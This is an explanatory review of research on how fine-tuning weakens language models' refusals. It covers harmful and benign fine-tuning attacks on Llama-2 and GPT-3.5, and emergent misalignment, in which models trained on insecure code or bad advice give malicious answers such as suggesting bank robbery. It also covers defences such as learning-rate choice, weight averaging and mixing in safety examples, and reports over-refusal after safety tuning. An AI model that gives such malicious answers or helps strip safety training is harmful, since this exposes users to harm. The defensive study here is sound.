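# Fine-Tuning Language Models Without Losing Their Safety Training: Regularised and Constrained Methods

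## How fine-tuning weakens a model's safety, and who controls the training

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller dataset, usually to make it better at one job, such as answering a bank's customers or writing code in a company's house style. The existing model is usually aligned, meaning that its developer has already trained it to refuse harmful requests and to behave safely in other ways. Fine-tuning can weaken this safety training, sometimes so much that the model answers almost any request, even when the new data is harmless. Researchers call this loss safety degradation. Some remedies change the fine-tuning run itself. Regularised methods penalise unwanted changes to the model by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises, and constrained methods limit or forbid certain changes.

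### What a fine-tuning run changes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. An aligned model refuses a harmful request because its weights give the opening words of a refusal a high probability after such a request. Further training adjusts these same weights, so it can change whether the model refuses.

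In supervised fine-tuning, the kind that most of this research studies, each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a response $y$ that the model should learn to give. Training tries to make one number small, the loss. The standard loss is the negative log-probability of each target token, summed over the response and over the dataset $D$:

$$L_{\text{FT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

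Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the response, and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before it. A target token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the target tokens that the model finds least likely have the most influence on training. For each small batch of examples, the training program calculates which change to the weights would lower the loss and adjusts them slightly in that direction. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, notes that developers use the same loss to train a model from scratch, except that fine-tuning leaves out the prompt tokens, so the model learns to produce responses but not to predict what users will ask.

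Updating every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, and many runs use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each original weight matrix $W_0$ and training two small matrices beside it, so that the layer computes with

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, it cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training starts. LoRA limits the update's rank but not its size, and a low-rank update can still be large enough to remove refusals.

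To say how far a run has moved a model, one needs something to measure from. That is the reference model, a frozen copy of the aligned model as it stood before fine-tuning. The commonest measure compares the two models' outputs, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their probabilities for the next token:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose that, after a harmful request, the reference model assigns probability 0.9 to a refusing word and 0.1 to a complying one, while the fine-tuned model assigns 0.5 to each. The divergence is then about 0.37 with the reference model as $P$ and about 0.51 with the fine-tuned model as $P$. Because the result depends on the order of the distributions, KL divergence is not a true distance,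 although practitioners often call it one.

Regularisation turns a measure of this sort into part of the loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{FT}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta, \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the reference model's weights, $R$ is some measure of change and $\lambda$ sets how much that change costs. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) uses KL divergence as $R$ and notes a convenience of LoRA here: switching off the added matrices gives back the original model, so the run needs no second copy in memory, only an extra pass through the network.

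### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, helped start research on how fine-tuning weakens a model's safety. A survey of the field, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), lists eight early works on the problem. But the 2023 study covered both deliberate and accidental damage, in a model that anyone could download (Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat) and one available only through OpenAI's service (GPT-3.5 Turbo).

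The test used 330 harmful instructions, thirty in each of eleven categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that received a 5. The researchers fine-tuned the models on up to a hundred openly harmful examples in some runs, and in others on ten examples that changed the model's stated identity but contained no openly harmful text. The remaining runs used popular public datasets that people choose for ordinary purposes: Alpaca and Dolly, which teach instruction-following, and LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches conversation about images.

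| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-changing examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct, 1 epoch | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

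(An epoch is one pass through the dataset. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the conversation.)

Just ten harmful examples took GPT-3.5 Turbo to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. Benign data did much less damage. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca added 26 percentage points, while the hundred harmful examples added 90. The comparison is loose because the benign runs made one pass through their data and the harmful runs made five, but the gap is wide on both models. The benign result is still harder for an honest developer to deal with, because a filter for harmful examples will find nothing to remove from Alpaca.

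In later work, the effect of benign fine-tuning appears more variable than those figures suggest. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned several families of aligned model on 100 benign examples and saw the attack success rate rise from near zero to as much as 85.7%. This rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Guo and colleagues counted every reply that a judging model labelled unsafe. Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate is stricter because it counts only replies with the top score, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

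At the other extreme, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B model on SST2, a sentiment-classification dataset, and it became barely more harmful. They had chosen a low learning rate (the size of each training step) partly because it kept that increase small. Benign fine-tuning can therefore remove anything from almost none to nearly all of a model's refusals, depending on the data, the settings and how the model was originally aligned.

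### Why refusals weaken

The usual explanation is catastrophic forgetting, an effect machine-learning researchers have long known about. The standard loss does not measure how a model responds to harmful requests unless the dataset happens to contain some. If the examples are all customer-service dialogues, the loss is the same whether or not the model would still refuse to help with a fraud. Because the same weights produce both the dialogues and the refusals, some of the training steps that improve the dialogues will also weaken the refusals, and no term in the loss counteracts this. Qi and colleagues offered forgetting as one possible cause. They also suggested that, because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, a dataset in which the assistant always complies may teach the model to comply in general. The two causes can easily operate together.

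Huang and colleagues did their own safety training on Llama-2-7B, so they had the alignment data and could test the model on it after fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model on SST2, a sentiment task, with harmful examples mixed in. The higher the harmful ratio (the share of harmful examples in the dataset), the higher the model's loss on the alignment data, but accuracy on the sentiment task barely changed. A developer who checked only utility, meaning performance on the fine-tuning task, would have missed the rise in alignment loss.

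In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's weights and safety changed during fine-tuning on benign data. They fine-tuned separate copies of a model on harmful answers and used the resulting difference in weights to define a "danger" direction. Then they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly and measured how far its weights moved in that direction. The movement grew throughout the run, while movement along a corresponding "safety" direction stayed close to zero. The model's safety score did not fall in proportion to the drift. It slipped from about 5 to 4 during the early, fast part of the drift, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. If this pattern is general, a model can have an acceptable safety score halfway through a run and still be unsafe by the end.

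After fine-tuning, a model apparently still detects that a request is harmful but has lost the connection between detecting harm and refusing, so "forgetting" may be the wrong word for the change. Guo and colleagues measured the strength of the refusal and compliance signals at each layer of a model, at the first token of its reply to a harmful prompt. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the refusal signal still rose through the later layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing the weights, and a few safety examples restored refusals. The lost connection affects mainly the first few tokens of the reply. This should make safety easier to preserve, because a method has to protect the connection but need not rebuild the underlying knowledge.

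KL divergence from the reference model partly predicts how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the loss of older abilities follows the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on prompts from the new task. A curve fitted to KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment, and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker relation, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and in some comparisons the larger divergence did not come with more forgetting. Both studies concern abilities such as general knowledge and following instructions, and neither shows that the same relation holds for refusals. It may not, because a model could stay close to its reference on customer-service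 prompts but move far from it on harmful ones, which the new task's data doesn't include.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on narrow data from one domain can also cause broad harmful behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

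Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also produced it by training on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, ran the coding experiment on four models, using the same training recipe with secure code as a control. On a scale of 0 to 100, where higher is more aligned, GPT-4.1 scored 93.3 before training, 93.6 after the secure code and 41.9 after the insecure code. Secure code also lowered the score of Qwen3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain), from 93.1 to 82.1, while insecure code lowered it to 61.0.

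Forgetting does not explain emergent misalignment well. The OpenAI group repeated their supervised experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. Attack success rate can also miss the problem, because the harm often appears as unprompted content in answers to innocent questions. A method that preserves refusals may therefore not prevent emergent misalignment, so a developer needs to test for loss of refusals and emergent misalignment separately.

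### Who controls the training

The usefulness of a protective method depends on who can apply it. In the simplest case, a developer tunes its own model for its own product. It picks the data, sets the loss and writes the deployed model's system prompt. It has every reason to keep the model safe, so its difficulties are noticing when fine-tuning weakens the model's safety and preventing this without losing too much performance on the task.

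In a fine-tuning service, customers upload data, and a provider runs the training and hosts the resulting model. Huang and colleagues assume that customers choose only the data, while the provider has full control of the training algorithm, its settings and the deployment, and may filter or alter the data. In practice, customers can have more control. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, they could also choose the number of epochs, and they supplied the system prompt in both training and testing. A customer who writes the deployment prompt can leave out any safety wording that the provider recommends, although a provider that hosts the model can add its own.

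Some customers will upload harmful examples on purpose, but Huang and colleagues think it is more common for customers to do so unknowingly, because they cannot or do not inspect the data they have collected. Either way, the provider is responsible for a model that runs on its servers. It could repeat the safety training after every job, but according to the survey, providers usually do not. The alignment data is typically large, so repeating the training for each request is expensive, and the extra training may spoil the customisation that the customer paid for. Methods that preserve safety during fine-tuning are therefore attractive to providers.

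The last situation is open-weight release, where anyone who downloads the weights, rather than the original developer, chooses the data, the loss and the deployment prompt. A careful user can apply every method available to the developer. But these methods offer no defence against an attacker who controls the training, because the attacker can leave them out.

Whoever controls a training run can change five things, most of which appear in the loss formula. The first is the settings, such as the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, which are not in the formula but determine how far and how abruptly the weights move. The second is the data $D$, to which a developer can add examples of refusal. The third is the prompts, which are part of $x$, and the system prompt used in training can differ from the one used afterwards. The fourth is the loss, which can include a further term that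 penalises distance from the reference model. The fifth is the permitted updates, meaning the values that $\theta$ may reach. The developer can freeze some weights or rule out certain directions of change, even where those changes would lower the loss.

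## What ordinary training settings do to safety

Every fine-tuning run needs a learning rate, a batch size and a number of epochs, so a developer can adjust these before adding any safety term to the loss. Developers often pick the values that score best on the new task. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the safety degradation earlier studies found with benign data comes from poor choices of these settings, not from an unavoidable trade-off between safety and usefulness.

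### Learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation

In its simplest form, one training step is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, g_t$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $g_t$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, averaged over one batch of examples. A larger batch makes the gradient depend less on a few odd examples. Gradient accumulation has the same effect on a computer with little memory: the program adds up the gradients of several batches before it takes a step.

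Larger batches and more gradient accumulation also mean fewer training steps. Dolly has about 14,400 examples, so one epoch takes 900 steps at a batch size of 16 but only about 56 at 256. Some of the apparent gain in safety could therefore come from training the model less. To account for this, Kim and colleagues ran the slower configurations for more epochs and checked that utility stayed similar.

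The experiments started with Llama-2-7B-Chat and the settings Qi and colleagues had used, including a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, then varied the learning rate from $1\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, the batch size from 16 to 256, and gradient accumulation from 1 to 20 batches. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation all reduced the attack success rate on a set of 520 harmful requests. With the best settings, it fell from 15.96% to 4.62% after training on Dolly, and from 18.46% to 8.08% after training on Alpaca. Utility, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10 on the instruction-following test MT-Bench, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 on Dolly and fell from 4.98 to 4.67 on Alpaca. Mixing safety examples into the training data gave attack success rates of 4.81% on Dolly and 9.81% on Alpaca, so better settings did about as well without any safety data.

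The effect of the number of epochs seems to depend on the learning rate. At $5\times10^{-5}$, the attack success rate rose early and stayed high regardless of the number of epochs. With a lower learning rate over the longer runs, it fell from 15.56% to 8.56%. This may be why earlier results conflict. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that one study found slightly less harm after five epochs than after one, while another found that harm generally grew. It also warns that researchers usually run such experiments only once, because of the cost, and that judging models can rate the same reply differently.

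Kim and colleagues repeated the Dolly comparison on two other small models and added harder tests. The table also includes their weight-averaging method, EMA, which the next part explains.

| Model and method | Direct harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, default settings | 15.96% | 57.50% | 80.48 |
| Llama-2-7B, best settings | 4.62% | 48.85% | 74.76 |
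| Llama-2-7B, EMA | 2.50% | 37.25% | 80.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, default settings | 63.46% | 83.10% | 88.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, best settings | 13.27% | 66.70% | 80.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, EMA | 3.08% | 70.55% | 87.62 |
| Phi-3-3B, default settings | 49.04% | 79.95% | 82.86 |
| Phi-3-3B, best settings | 18.27% | 65.65% | 77.62 |
| Phi-3-3B, EMA | 1.54% | 49.35% | 78.57 |

The gains are large on direct requests, but even with the best settings the models still answered about half or more of the disguised ones (jailbreaks). Kim and colleagues give no jailbreak rates for the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of this weakness was already there. The best settings also lowered scores on harmless prompts by between five and nine points. These harmless prompts come from the same collection as the jailbreaks, so some of that drop may be over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests because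 they resemble harmful ones.

The figures of 15.96% and 4.62% come from crude keyword matching, which counts a reply as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "illegal", "As an" and "Hello!". A reply that said "Hello!" and then complied with a harmful request would therefore count as safe. However, GPT-4o's ratings moved in the same direction. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), the average after fine-tuning on Dolly fell from 1.594 to 1.338.

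### Averaging the weights during training

Finding good settings takes many trial runs. As an alternative that works with fixed settings, Kim and colleagues propose an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights. Alongside the weights $\theta_t$ that training adjusts, the program keeps a second set, which starts as a copy of the aligned model. After each step it updates the second set by the rule

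$$\theta_{\text{EMA},t} = \eta\,\theta_{\text{EMA},t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

where $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old average that remains. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and training moves it to 1, then 2, then 3:

| Step | Trained weight | Average with η = 0.9 | Average with η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.29 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 2.67 |

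At step 2 with $\eta = 0.9$, for example, the average is $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.29$. The average stays closer to the start than the trained weight does because it blends all the positions so far, including the starting one. After $t$ steps, the starting weight's share of the average is $\eta^t$. After three steps, that share is 73% for $\eta = 0.9$ but under 2% for $\eta = 0.25$.

That share soon shrinks to practically zero for both values within the 900 steps of one Dolly epoch. The average then only lags training, by about nine steps at 0.9 and a third of a step at 0.25. Yet Kim and colleagues found the best balance of safety and utility at $\eta = 0.25$ (their description of the set-up gives 0.1), where the attack success rate after fine-tuning on Dolly was 2.70% and utility was 4.33. At 0.4 the attack success rate fell to zero, but utility dropped to 3.29. Averaging every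 fifth or tenth step instead of every step brought the attack success rate back above 12%.

The published formula does not explain effects this large. The code may also have pulled the trained weights back towards the original model, or restarted each step from the average, which would act roughly like a lower learning rate. A developer who implements the formula literally may not get the same results.

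The idea behind the method, that staying near the original weights protects refusals, has better evidence. Across Kim and colleagues' runs, models whose weights had moved further tended to have higher attack success rates. Blending the original weights back into a finished model lowered that rate while utility stayed fairly steady. When the researchers added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared at a noise level where utility was falling only slowly. They suggest that the range of weights that keeps a model safe is narrower than the range that keeps it useful, so large steps can make a model unsafe while it remains useful. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) similarly finds that low learning rates implicitly favour keeping the original model's features and abilities. Adding a penalty on weight change to the loss pursues the same aim explicitly.

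### Similarity between alignment data and fine-tuning data

With the same default settings, some datasets damage safety far more than others. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction-following dataset, and measured an attack success rate of 0.0%, compared with 15.96% for a similar amount of Dolly. The model trained on ORCA also had better utility.

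Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, investigated whether the loss of safety depends on how the fine-tuning data relates to the data used to teach the model to refuse. Developers rarely publish their alignment data, so the researchers aligned Llama-2 base models themselves. Their safety data was 7,774 harmful prompts with responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

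To measure similarity, they passed every example through a chat model without safety training and recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last token of the response. They compared two examples by the cosine of the angle between their lists, $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A value near 1 means the model represents the two examples almost identically. For each safety example, they averaged this value over the whole fine-tuning dataset. They then aligned separate models on the 5,000 most similar safety examples, the 5,000 least similar and a random 5,000, and repeated this with sets of 1,000. Finally, they fine-tuned each model and measured the share of unsafe replies to the harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues had compiled.

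Models usually stayed safer when their alignment data was dissimilar to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations with summaries, Llama-2-13B gave unsafe replies to 80.33% of the instructions if its 5,000 safety examples were similar to SAMSum and 70.00% if they were dissimilar. This gap of 10.33 percentage points matches the study's headline figure. On the smaller Llama-2-7B, the gaps were 5 points after Alpaca and about 3 after SAMSum, and chance alone could produce differences of that size on a few hundred prompts. Part of the 13B gap may also predate fine-tuning, because the models aligned on similar data were already less safe on average (16.67% unsafe replies against 10.33%).

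Most of the damage remained even with the favourable choice, safety data dissimilar to the fine-tuning data. In that case, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised Llama-2-7B's rate of unsafe replies from about 7% to 39.67%. Using all 7,774 safety examples, regardless of similarity, gave a lower rate of 32.33%.

Kim and colleagues' data suggest the opposite. ORCA, the harmless dataset in their comparison, was the most similar to a public set of safety examples. They used a different measure of similarity. All their values were close to zero (0.013 for ORCA and 0.002 for Dolly), so they doubted that similarity could explain much. With only three datasets, the comparison does not refute Hsiung and colleagues, but it makes similarity a doubtful guide for choosing data.

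The finding is also hard for most developers to use, since they do not have the alignment data. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that the provider of a fine-tuning service could keep several aligned models and, for each uploaded dataset, choose the model whose alignment data is least similar to it.

### Tests from 2026

Wang and colleagues come closest to replicating the learning-rate result. They divided Dolly into five groups by predicted risk to safety and trained Qwen3-8B on each at several learning rates. Lower rates did less damage. At $1\times10^{-5}$, training on the riskiest group produced an attack success rate of 13.9%, far below the results at higher rates. The groups kept the same order of risk at every learning rate, so lower rates reduced the effect of the data without removing it.

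Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found a similar pattern for older abilities in general. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, a run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on older abilities. In their main experiments, they measured nine kinds of older ability, two of which concern safety (refusing harmful prompts and resisting jailbreaks). An average over all nine can hide a loss of safety, since it would fall by only 4.4 points if both safety scores fell by 20 and the rest held steady.

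Their advice on batch size seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who favour large batches. The difference comes largely from the learning rate. Large batches steady training when the learning rate is high. When it is low, the model needs more steps, and small batches provide more of them in a fixed number of epochs. It therefore makes sense to lower the learning rate first and then choose a batch size that still lets the model learn the task.

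Joshi and colleagues also propose two rules for choosing settings. One picks the run with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change in older abilities. The other picks the run with the largest gain among those that lose no more than a set amount of older abilities. The second rule suits safety better because a developer can limit the attack success rate directly, so a large gain on the task cannot make up for lost refusals.

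Studies disagree about how much a low learning rate reduces task performance. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that a fixed small rate failed to reach competitive accuracy on its target tasks, and proposes varying the rate with the loss during training. The method is meant for teaching models new facts and rare vocabulary, which may need larger updates than a change of format or style. Some trade-off between safety and capability may remain under any settings. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive theoretical limits on it in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*.

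Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 benign Alpaca examples, which raised its attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. This result is weaker evidence against Kim and colleagues than it first appears. The learning rate was $5\times10^{-5}$, the highest that Kim and colleagues tried on Llama-2, and the model lost so much general knowledge that a developer would reject it on utility alone. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and to 28.0% after 5,000 examples, barely better than guessing among four options.

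In Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs, the attack success rate for Llama was only 2.4% after training on 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000, even though its MMLU score was still 65.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was only 9.1% after 5,000 examples. All the runs used the same learning rate, so a lower one might have helped Llama. Still, a cautious method that works on a small dataset may fail on a larger one, and a general-knowledge test such as MMLU would not reveal the failure.

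### Datasets that contain harmful examples

Kim and colleagues tested benign data and one set of ten identity-changing examples of the kind Qi and colleagues used. Better settings cut the attack success rate on that set from 45.77% to zero. They did not test data with harmful questions and answers, where there is good reason to expect a different result. Losing refusals is a side effect of training on benign data, and smaller steps can reduce it. When the data is harmful, however, answering harmful requests is part of what lowers the training loss, so settings gentle enough to prevent it may also prevent the model from learning the rest of the data.

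Fine-tuning on harmful examples can greatly weaken a model's safety training even with a low learning rate and few steps. An extended version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* lists the settings for its harmful runs: a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$, the lowest that Kim and colleagues tried on Llama-2, and five epochs on 100 harmful examples in batches of 20, for a total of 25 steps. Llama-2-7B models aligned on 5,000 safety examples went from about 7% unsafe replies to between 66% and 70%. It made little difference whether the alignment data was similar to the fine-tuning data.

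A small share of harmful data can undo a model's safety training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on benign data raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. But when 5% of the training data consisted of harmful questions and answers, the attack success rate under LoRA reached 94–96%.

Training settings still affect safety when a developer adds a dedicated defence. *Antibody* (2026) tests two defences against harmful fine-tuning. Under the older one, Booster, harmful replies increased sharply with more epochs and with higher learning rates. The newer one kept its harmful score below 10% even after 100 epochs, but the score began to climb once the learning rate reached $1\times10^{-4}$. A provider that accepts customers' data should therefore limit the learning rate and the number of epochs even if it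 uses another defence. It cannot rely on those limits alone unless it knows the data is clean.

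## Adding safety examples to the training data

Benign fine-tuning data usually contains no harmful requests, so the standard loss does not penalise the model when it stops refusing them. The most direct remedy is to add harmful requests paired with refusals. The developer decides what share of the training data these pairs should make up, shuffles them into the user's examples and trains with the standard loss. The training program needs no changes, and the finished model runs as fast as before. Training takes longer in proportion to the number of added examples.

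Mixing in safety examples is a simple kind of regularisation. If a share $r$ of the mixed data consists of safety examples, and all examples are of similar length, then minimising the average loss over the mixture is the same as minimising

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \frac{r}{1-r}\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where each term on the right is the average loss on one kind of example. A share of 5% gives the safety term a weight of about 0.05, 10% gives 0.11 and 50% gives 1. This term involves no reference model. It pulls the fine-tuned model towards refusals that somebody has written, whether or not the aligned model would have given them.

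### How many examples are enough

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how the number of safety examples affects a model. They randomly selected 2,000 questions from a public dataset in which people had tried to get harmful replies from a chatbot. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each question as an instruction and wrote a safe response, usually a refusal, and the researchers reviewed the responses by hand. They then added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 instructions from Alpaca. They trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture for four epochs, using LoRA with rank 4 and a learning rate of $1\times10^{-4}$. The three models behaved similarly, and the detailed results are for LLaMA 7B.

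The model trained on Alpaca alone gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. For the larger tests, they used a model that predicts human ratings of harm, with OpenAI's moderation tool as a second measure. By both measures, harmfulness fell with the first 100 safety examples. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, about 2% to 5% of the mixture, was enough to reduce it substantially.

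General ability barely changed:

| Safety examples added | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 1,000 | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83 |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

(The first three columns are scores on question-answering tests. The last is the percentage of replies that ChatGPT preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, and its differences are within the margin of error.)

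These tests would not reveal over-refusal, because they rarely contain harmless requests that sound dangerous. To test for it, Bianchi and colleagues used 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, a test suite built for this purpose. One prompt asks where the user can shoot a photo. Models trained on more safety examples refused more of these prompts, and the model trained on 2,000 refused more than half. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few such harmless requests. A model trained on alarming words only in requests it should refuse may learn to refuse any request that contains them.

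The phrasing of the safety examples also mattered. In one comparison, models trained on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples rewritten as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") or on an even mix of the two. Even without safety data, the model rejected a hateful claim when asked for its opinion but argued for the claim when instructed to. Safety examples should therefore include the kinds of requests that users will make.

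All three models were base models, trained to predict text but without any safety training. The study therefore shows that a few hundred examples can add refusals to a model that lacks them. Preserving an aligned model's refusals is a different task, which could be easier because the model already refuses, or harder because a few hundred examples cover far fewer kinds of harm than the original alignment data did. Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since they fine-tuned an aligned Llama-2 model on Dolly mixed with safety examples and kept its attack success rate under 5%.

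### Choosing examples that the model gets wrong

The natural safety examples to add when fine-tuning an aligned model are the ones its developer used to align it, but developers rarely publish them. Public safety datasets are easy to get, but some do more harm than good. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) fine-tuned four models on five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions, with safety data making up 10% of each mixture. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies to test prompts, averaged over the tasks. Aegis and BeaverTails are public datasets, and the last column is the researchers' own method.

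| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Examples the model generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

Adding BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe than adding nothing. Fang and colleagues attribute this to public datasets' narrow coverage and lack of careful checking. A developer who chooses a dataset because its name or description mentions safety should at least read a sample of the responses before mixing it in.

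In their own method, the researchers generate safety data by prompting the aligned model to write requests on a list of safety topics, which it then answers. Filters remove duplicates, irrelevant requests, and trivial or garbled text. A separate safety classifier flags unsafe answers, usually fewer than 10% of the total. The researchers replace these with safe answers and draw half of the training examples from this corrected group, as far as the supply allows. OLMo 2's developer published its alignment data, so the researchers could compare the original data with the generated data directly. Mixing in the original data left 0.60% of replies unsafe, about the same as with the generated data. Task accuracy usually stayed within about a percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. Mistral was an exception, as its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a pronoun test and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical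 questions.

The corrected answers are probably so useful because the model assigns them a low probability, so training on them changes its weights more than training on refusals it already gives. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DataRx*. They gave three aligned models harmful prompts from Aegis and, for each model, separated the prompts it refused from those it answered. They then used the same one-sentence refusal as the target for every prompt, so that only the prompts differed. Models fine-tuned with prompts they had answered had lower attack success rates than those fine-tuned with prompts they had refused.

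DataRx turns this two-way split into a ranking. It starts with two small sets of harmful requests, one with refusals and one with compliant answers, and averages the model's internal state over each set at every layer. These averages are the refusal centre $C_r$ and the compliance centre $C_c$. For any request and response, a refusal score $R$ measures how much closer the internal state $h$ is to the refusal centre, averaged over the model's $N$ layers:

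$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\left[\cos\!\big(h^l(x,y),\,C_r^l\big) - \cos\!\big(h^l(x,y),\,C_c^l\big)\right]$$

DataRx computes $R$ once with the safe response from the dataset and once with the model's own response to the same request. It then adds the candidates with the largest difference between the two values to the training data. When the added safety examples came from BeaverTails and equalled 1% of the task data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average attack success rate over seven tasks of 59.23% with random selection and 13.70% with DataRx. So BeaverTails contains useful examples, even though a random selection from it works poorly.

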